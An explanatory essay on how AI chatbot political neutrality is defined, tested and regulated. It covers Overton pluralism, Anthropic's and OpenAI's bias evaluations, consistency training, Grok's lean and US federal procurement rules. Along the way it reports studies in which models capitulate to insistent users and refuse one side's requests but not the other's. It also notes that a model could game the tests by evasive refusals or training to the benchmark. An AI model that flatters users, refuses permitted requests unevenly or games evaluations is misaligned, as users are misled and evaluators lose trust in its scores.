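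Fisher and colleagues also argue that outsiders cannot verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. They overstate the uncertainty about consequences, since randomised experiments can measure a chatbot's average effect on opinions. Their technical argument is that training data and raters are biased, and that a model whose answers are neutral on average can still give biased individual answers. The second point applies to targets that average over many answers. An Overton-pluralistic model must get each answer right, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel out.

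Ceron and colleagues, who compared models' opinions with their training data, similarly argue that real neutrality is impossible. Their reason is that giving every opinion an equal opportunity could mean allowing apologies for Nazism, which would violate constitutions or human rights. This argument rules out neutrality defined as equal space for all opinions, but few people propose that definition. Ceron and colleagues instead propose that developers document their training data. Documentation would help outsiders trace a slant to its source, but developers would still have to decide how the model should answer.

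Fisher and colleagues reply to their own argument that neutrality comes in degrees, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They propose eight ways of approximating it. Some apply to single answers, where a model might refuse, present all reasonable views or label its answer as biased. Others apply to a whole system or to all the systems on the market, where many chatbots with different slants could balance one another.

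Two of the eight "approximations" of neutrality conflict. "Uniform neutrality" means giving the same answer whoever is asking, and "reflective neutrality" means mirroring each user's bias, which Fisher and colleagues themselves rate as unfair. A model that gets closer to one usually gets further from the other, so they cannot both approximate the same ideal. It makes more sense to treat the eight as separate properties, some of which a developer can achieve almost completely. For example, a model may well give Democrats and Republicans the same answer to the same question, even though no model can be neutral in every sense at once.

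Political philosophers distinguish between neutrality in a policy's effects, in its aims and in its justification. Fisher and colleagues quote John Rawls on neutrality of aims, which requires the state to do nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive view of life over another. They cite Merrill and Weinstock on neutrality of justification, which requires that the reasons behind political principles not assume that one idea of the good life is superior. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality of justification may be possible for anyone who grants that it rests on values such as tolerance.

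For a chatbot, neutrality of justification is a test of the developer's rules. A developer may have the model correct the claim that people are not warming the climate, because the evidence contradicts it, even if the tax's opponents lose some support as a result. The same rule would require the model to correct supporters who claim that the tax would raise nobody's costs. But the developer may not have the model leave out the case for subsidies on the grounds that a tax is better. Rules can be a pretext, so an outsider would have to check whether the model corrects both sides' errors equally readily.

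### Who decides what is settled

False balance, or bothsidesism, means giving unsupported claims the same standing as well-supported ones. Fisher et al. and Sorensen et al. both warn that pluralistic answers can produce it. In the carbon tax example, the model can avoid false balance by separating a group's conclusion from the belief behind it. The 10% who hold the false belief oppose the tax, but so do the 20% who prefer subsidies, so the answer can include the case against the tax without the false claim. It can also mention that some people hold the false belief and explain why it is wrong.

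This works only if someone has already decided which claims are false. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer "correct" if it can be conclusively verified or if an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree. Both definitions mix evidence with popularity. A false belief held by 10% or 30% of people could count as reasonable because it is common, unless developers rule it out separately. They suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each answer has. The model would have to report the two separately, since a claim can have many believers and no good evidence.

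Stray and colleagues discuss a rule based only on how many people hold a view. If an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population is guaranteed a place. In the example, only the tax's supporters would be guaranteed a place in an answer with room for three positions. The camp that prefers subsidies would need room for five, and the camp that denies human-caused warming would need room for ten. The rule is fair between people, but whoever sets the length of the answer also decides which minorities appear in it.

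The researchers chose policy questions that depend on values, so their study doesn't show what happens when one side rejects a settled fact. They expect people to mark down misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy. That is plausible when readers on one side know that a claim is false. But the 10% might also mark down an answer that corrects them, and the equal-approval answer might then omit the correction.

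People also disagree about which questions have two sides. One participant, rating a balanced answer on school vouchers, wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin." On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Fisher and colleagues faced the same problem when they tested models on 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They had decided that these rights needed no balancing, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 69% of the time, while GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. Whether Claude's answers were neutral or falsely balanced depends on whether the reader considers human rights settled.

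Even a detailed definition of neutrality leaves room for judgement. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of Wikipedia and xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, defined a neutral text in part as one that presents "all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally" and does not exaggerate fringe views. Four AI models then rated articles. Their agreement was 0.42 for Wikipedia and 0.38 for Grokipedia, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most ratings were within one point of one another, so large disagreements were rare, but an article could still look more or less neutral depending on which model rated it.

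Models also have trouble counting viewpoints. In *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026), models that read paragraphs combining several arguments tended to overestimate the number of distinct opinions. A model that mistakes two wordings of one argument for two views may give that side extra space while trying to include everyone.

Coverage is still far from complete. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 1,208 Americans judge how well eight models represented the range of views on 60 questions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 means every view is represented. The project's website also compares seven models' coverage with their perceived political slant and reports a trade-off (correlation −0.41), in which models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted. With only seven models, a correlation of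 that size could easily be due to chance.

### A centre that moves

Any target that refers to public opinion must specify which public. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore separate the question of what a model should do with disagreement from the question of whose disagreement counts. If 90% of people in cities and 50% in the countryside support the carbon tax, and the two groups are equally large, the national figure of 70% describes neither group. A model can even match the national figure while reversing the groups' views. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two equally large groups support a proposal at rates of 80% and 20%, and the model attributes 20% to the first group and 80% to the second, which still gives the correct overall figure of 50%.

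Moving to another country has the same effect. If another country divided 30/50/20 on the tax, its median voter would prefer subsidies. A chatbot that supported the tax would match the median voter in the first country and side with a minority in the second. A company could use each country's polls, but then people in the two countries would get different answers about the same tax, and polls do not exist for most questions.

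The language of a prompt affects what models write when asked to be neutral. Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Differences involving language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as differences involving the model. But systematic factors accounted for only 12% of all the variation, and most of the rest came from how the request was worded.

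These shifts do not look like an adjustment to local opinion. No language leaned consistently to one side across topics, and the researchers found no link between the shifts and cultural values beyond chance. All the models received the same translated phrases, so some of the effect may come from the translations.

The centre also moves over time. Fu and colleagues define the set of acceptable views as one that changes with norms, so a model trained on old text or old surveys may present an outdated range. Updating the model would not always improve it. A model that matched American opinion in the 1950s would have opposed interracial marriage, and a neutral account of that debate would have treated a ban as a reasonable option. Anyone who considers those answers wrong is relying on a standard other than public opinion, such as equal rights.

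### Moral questions

People might still disagree about whether abortion should be legal even if every relevant fact were settled. A developer therefore cannot use evidence alone to decide which views to include, and the alternatives all involve moral choices. Counting supporters makes a view's inclusion depend on its popularity. Using human rights as the standard excludes some popular views, and people disagree about which rights exist. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a correct answer covers moral claims that almost everyone accepts, such as that slavery is wrong, but it cannot help a developer decide which views on abortion to include.

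The form of an answer can also favour one moral outlook. Stray and colleagues' balanced answers ended with a sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Someone who believes that abortion is murder, or that banning it violates a basic right, may not see the issue as a trade-off. Some people who disliked the answers they read complained that the AI applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems, which felt dehumanising. A model can reduce this problem by giving each side's reasons in that side's own terms, but some readers will object to any answer that includes the other side.

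Despite these difficulties, some targets are less arbitrary than others. A model can state well-established facts, explain the main moral positions, give everyone who asks the same question much the same answer, and help both sides equally well with their essays. These aims are compatible, and the approval ratings suggest that many people on both sides would accept such answers. Developers would still have to choose which positions to include and defend that choice.

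### Diverse overall, but not for each user

A model can look diverse across many conversations while echoing the user in each one, so Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three requirements for a single conversation. The model should acknowledge that the view under discussion is only one of several, point out when other reasonable views or evidence conflict with what the user has said, and change its position only for good reasons, not because the user insists.

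Their point about echoing is a sound objection to distributional pluralism, as the flattering model in the carbon tax example shows. It is a weaker objection to Overton pluralism, which requires every answer to include the other reasonable views. A model that drops those views once a user gets annoyed no longer meets that definition, although testing only its first reply would not reveal the change.

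Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how often models give in, using two-turn conversations in which a user makes a claim and then, whatever the model replies, insists on a stronger version without a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. Annotators classed 18% of Claude's changes of position as principled and 49% as capitulation, compared with 11% and 62% for GPT-4o.

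The first pair of figures is less damning than it looks, because a third of the users' claims were broadly correct and the topics included health and personal finance as well as civic life. The second pair depends heavily on the coding rules. The user never gave a new reason, so the model had little chance to make a principled change. Annotators also had to count ambiguous cases as capitulation, which would tend to make the capitulation rates too high, although the paper describes them as lower bounds.

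Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a "principled" change is itself a value judgement, and that a panel might disagree about whether personal experience is as good a reason as a scientific study. Their score also has a loophole like the one in the paired-prompt test. A model gets full marks if it holds its position while acknowledging other views, so a model that never changed its position could score perfectly. To distinguish principled consistency from stubbornness, the test would need to include some users who respond with a good argument.

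## How companies and governments test for neutrality

A company that wants a neutral chatbot has to turn one of these definitions into rules for the model and then check whether the model follows them. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test in the autumn of 2025, and the US government has made neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. AI judges produce nearly all the published scores, so the scores depend heavily on the criteria the judges apply.

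### Anthropic's paired prompts

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in words their supporters would accept. Anthropic puts these rules in its app's system prompt. It also rewards Claude during training for matching written character traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Another trait is to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", which is hard to reconcile with making the best case for each side.

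The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Both prompts in a pair make the same kind of request, such as an essay or a funny story, but from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. According to Anthropic's technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, each pair either passes or fails, and a model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

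Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic found that system prompts can change the scores noticeably, so the ranking may partly reflect this difference in prompts.

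Claude was also grading its own answers. To check for favouritism, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two judges agreed on 92% of pairs. Because most pairs pass, the judges would agree often even by chance. Two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when the judges disagreed, GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. With a lenient judge, a model could therefore pass by politely avoiding one side's requests.

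More recent models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, or about 23 failed pairs instead of 69. The improvement came from requests to write humorous political stories and to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

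A model could still score well on the main measure by refusing both sides or flattering both. Anthropic also reports how often models refuse and how often their answers acknowledge opposing views, which would help reveal this. Neither figure shows which side a model takes when it has to choose. The prompts and grading instructions are public, so outsiders can repeat the test, but a developer could also train a model to do well on it.

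### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's Model Spec makes objectivity the default, with the user in control. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five wordings for each of 100 topics. The neutral question on immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The most charged conservative question says that the country is "being invaded" and asks why it doesn't use the military.

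A GPT-5 model grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five problems:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and strengthening the political stance in the question.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one legitimate view when the user didn't ask for a one-sided answer.
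- **Political refusals:** declining a political question without a good reason.

The older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

OpenAI also applied its grader to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The rate among political responses would be more useful, because the total includes recipes, homework and computer code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, nearly 1% of those could show signs of bias and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

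The escalation measure is the part of this test most relevant to polarization, because it penalises a model for pushing users further in the direction they already lean. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argued that the test's content doesn't match OpenAI's language about objectivity. That is a fair criticism of the word "objectivity", because several of the five problems concern how ChatGPT talks to people rather than whether its answers are accurate. But a chatbot that stopped validating users' political views would still be less likely to widen the gap between political camps.

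A model could score well by copying the even tone of the reference answers while still favouring one side in small ways. For example, it might usually write that Democrats "noted" something and Republicans "claimed" it. Each answer would look acceptable alone, so a judge that sees one answer at a time might never detect the pattern. OpenAI has also held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, which might catch problems that GPT-5 misses.

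Both companies also send their prompts without any chat history, so their tests would miss the tailoring that the Princeton researchers detected by switching ChatGPT's memory on and off.

### Seven kinds of covert bias

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the Center for AI Safety, tried to measure what it calls covert political bias, meaning small patterns that are hard to see in a single answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 answered a request to criticise Christianity with a long list of harms. Asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a more careful critique that separated the religion from extremist movements.

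The researchers list 38 techniques in seven categories:

- **Information selection:** leaving out inconvenient facts, or treating a group's most extreme members as typical.
- **Framing and emphasis:** giving one side more space, or adopting its vocabulary ("undocumented immigrant" or "illegal alien").
- **Linguistic manipulation:** hedging the facts that help one side while stating the other side's flatly.
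- **Agency and causality:** blaming one side's failures on character and the other's on circumstances.
- **Sourcing and authority:** citing "the respected analyst" for one side and "the partisan blogger" for the other.
- **Rhetorical deflection:** answering a criticism by pointing to an opponent's similar fault.
- **Epistemic double standards:** demanding stronger evidence from one side.

Their test pairs 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. Five prompt wordings ask the model to describe each subject as good, bad, right or wrong, which makes 1,000 pairs of prompts. For **sentiment consistency**, an AI judge uses the list of techniques to look for differences in rhetoric between the two answers. For **helpfulness consistency**, it rates how directly and substantively each answer does what the user asked. A model that hedges everything can do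 well on sentiment but not on helpfulness, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever it is told can do the reverse.

To measure helpfulness consistency, the judge scores each answer separately, and the researchers average the scores. Despite its name, the measure does not compare the two sides. If partial help counts as half, a model that fully helped the left and refused the right would score 50%, the same as one that partially helped both.

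Sentiment consistency does compare the sides, but it assumes that the paired subjects deserve similar treatment. One pair is "systemic racism" and "rugged individualism", so the test includes requests to argue that each is good. Sensible answers to those two requests would sound very different. A perfect sentiment score is therefore not clearly desirable, although large differences between models may still be meaningful. Anthropic's pairs avoid much of this problem because both prompts concern the same topic.

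### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues then used the same ideas to train Qwen3-14B, a small open model. They took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and built two sets of 500 prompts.

The helpfulness set contains prompts about how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position, policy or figure is. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, and the reward rises from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct, thoughtful answer.

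Prompts in the sentiment set simply say "Tell me about" a topic. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference texts in advance, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge places the model's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) and gives it a separate score for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two parts:

| Slant of the answer | Broken answer | Evasive answer | Substantive answer |
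|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (3) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Slight (2 or 4) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong (1 or 5) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying keeps balanced but empty answers from getting a high reward. A substantive answer with a slight slant gets a higher reward than a balanced, evasive one. The training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and those with above-average rewards become more likely.

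Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training, and GPT-5.5 judged the final results. The table also includes two tests the model was not trained for. One is Anthropic's even-handedness test. The other scores a model's choices between pairs of US policy proposals on an axis where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5.

| Model | Sentiment consistency (%) | Helpfulness consistency (%) | Even-handedness (%) | Policy choices |
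|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 90 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1 | 82.9 | – | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 | +3.0 |

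The trained model beat every commercial one on both of the researchers' own measures. Some of that advantage arises because two of the five test wordings closely resemble the helpfulness prompts used in training. The rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test is better evidence, because its prompts differ substantially from the training prompts and the judge compares the two answers directly.

In a further test, the model chose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups. From its choices, the researchers calculated how many people from one group it treated as equal to one person from another. Before training, it typically valued people of various political orientations differently from moderates by a factor of about 28. After training, the factor was about 5, which is still far from equal treatment. For racial groups compared with white people, the factor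 fell from about 38 to about 3. The training included no mention of these trade-offs, so it affected more than the wording of political essays.

Three other AI judges also put the trained model first, although its sentiment score ranged from 45.2% to 61.5% depending on the judge. The ranking of the commercial models changed with the judge, even though the paper reports that the ranking of models stays the same under every judge. GPT-5.5 had the highest average of the six when it judged itself, but the other three judges all put it fourth. These models were only a few points apart, so a single judge's ranking of them means little.

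The training also depends on what Gemini treats as left and right. Phan and colleagues checked that the two reference texts for each topic were clearly different and that neither leaned the wrong way, but not that they were equally far from the middle. If the left-wing text were mild and the right-wing text strong, an answer halfway between them would lean right. The researchers acknowledge that the model would inherit any such imbalance, that their topics come from US and Western politics, and that their tests cover only single answers.

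Instructions alone worked less well. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's app, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The instructions made Claude more cautious with everyone, which is an equal but not very useful way to treat people.

Newer models have not scored consistently better. The average of the two measures was 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5. It fell from 62.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 56.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose from 36.5% for Claude 3 Opus to 51.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. These swings seem to reflect changes in post-training more than growing ability.

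### How far Grok moved

xAI's Grok is the best-known attempt to move a chatbot away from the usual left-of-centre lean. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has repeatedly attacked rival chatbots as "woke". On the policy axis, Grok 4.3 was the only tested model on the Republican side of zero. It stood 8 points to the right of Claude Opus 4.7 and 11 to the right of GPT-5.5, compared with the 19 points between Biden and Romney. This fits the *Financial Times* simulation and the Brazilian tests, which also placed Grok to the right of its competitors.

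Phan and colleagues measured those distances from other companies' models. They did not place earlier versions of Grok on the axis, so the figures don't show how far xAI moved its own model or how it did so. The axis may also be distorted, because a Llama model simulated the politicians' choices, and models that play partisans tend to exaggerate the distance between the parties. If that happened here, real Republicans are closer to the centre, and to Grok, than they appear on the axis.

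A model can score near the political centre and still treat the two sides unequally. Grok 4.3 was closer to zero on the axis than any other model, yet it passed only 53% of the pairs in Anthropic's test, while GPT-5.5, which was much further to the left, passed 90%. The test score doesn't measure which side Grok treated better. Grok 4 passed 96% when Anthropic ran the test in 2025, but Anthropic used xAI's system prompt and a different judge, so the change of version may not explain the whole drop.

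### Do people agree with the AI judges?

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant when popular models discussed contentious topics, as Harrison (2025) reports for Stanford's business school. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral produced answers that more users trusted.

The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of left-wing slant than the Republicans'. Republicans might see left-wing bias in any answer they disliked, but the hostile media effect would lead Democrats to see right-wing bias. An answer that seems slanted is not necessarily unfair, however, because an accurate answer can sound left-wing when the facts on that question favour the left.

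The company tests do not show whether AI judges detect what these people saw. Anthropic reports that human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar test, less often than the AI judges did. It concludes that the AI judges are more consistent, which is true but doesn't make them more accurate. Judges trained on similar text with similar methods could agree because they miss the same things. Phan and colleagues used no human ratings. OpenAI wrote the reference answers it used to check its grader.

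GPT-5.5 scored 90% for even-handedness, but in the study of balanced approval, conservatives liked ordinary answers from the closely related GPT-5.4 noticeably less than liberals did. Both results can be right, because a model that writes equally good essays for each side on request may still slant its ordinary answers. Giving the same answers to AI judges and to panels of Republicans and Democrats would show how often the judges pass an answer that one party considers slanted.

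### The US rules on "woke AI"

President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on July 23, 2025. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, not to chatbots in general. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the budget office's guidance to agencies, quotes the order's two principles:

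- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This is close to neutrality of aims. A slant that a model picked up by accident from web text would not obviously break this rule. A deliberately partisan model might also satisfy it if users could see the model's instructions, but the model would still have to meet the broader demand for nonpartisan tools.

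The two principles can conflict. Phan and colleagues cite Fulay and colleagues (2024), who found that training models to be truthful itself produced a left-leaning slant. If the same happened to a vendor's model, the vendor could not tell from the guidance how much of the slant to remove.

The guidance also sets no passing score. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its evaluations, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as the guidance's example of paired political prompts. An agency can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor could therefore satisfy much of the process with good paperwork and a test it designed and graded itself.

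Hickok (2026) criticises this reliance on self-evaluation and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to change only where practicable or before extending them. The lack of a pass mark can reasonably be defended, because there is no agreed measure of political bias and an official score would let whoever runs the government decide where the centre is. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the guidance reads more like the rules for high-risk contracts than the order's campaign against "wokeness". The guidance uses the word "woke" only in the order's name, although David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, had described diversity, equity and inclusion as the order's main target.

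The rules also give companies a commercial reason to publish favourable test results. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released its results while the administration was intensifying its campaign. This incentive is a reason to prefer tests that outsiders can repeat, as Phan and colleagues did with Anthropic's.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy put the guidance into practice in May with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the clause, including its "unbiased AI principles"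 and the possible exclusion of open-source models.

The GSA issued the clause around October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that it took effect on October 19 with some of the changes industry had requested. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) found that some people who had commented on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The budget office's guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to those systems anyway. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its own purchasing officials a memo on the two principles in October. The budget office's guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

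The European Union's AI Act does not require chatbots to be politically neutral, but its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a particular slant, since services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values". A model sold in several countries may therefore have to meet conflicting political requirements. The US guidance accounts for this by letting agencies ask vendors what they changed to comply with foreign regulations.
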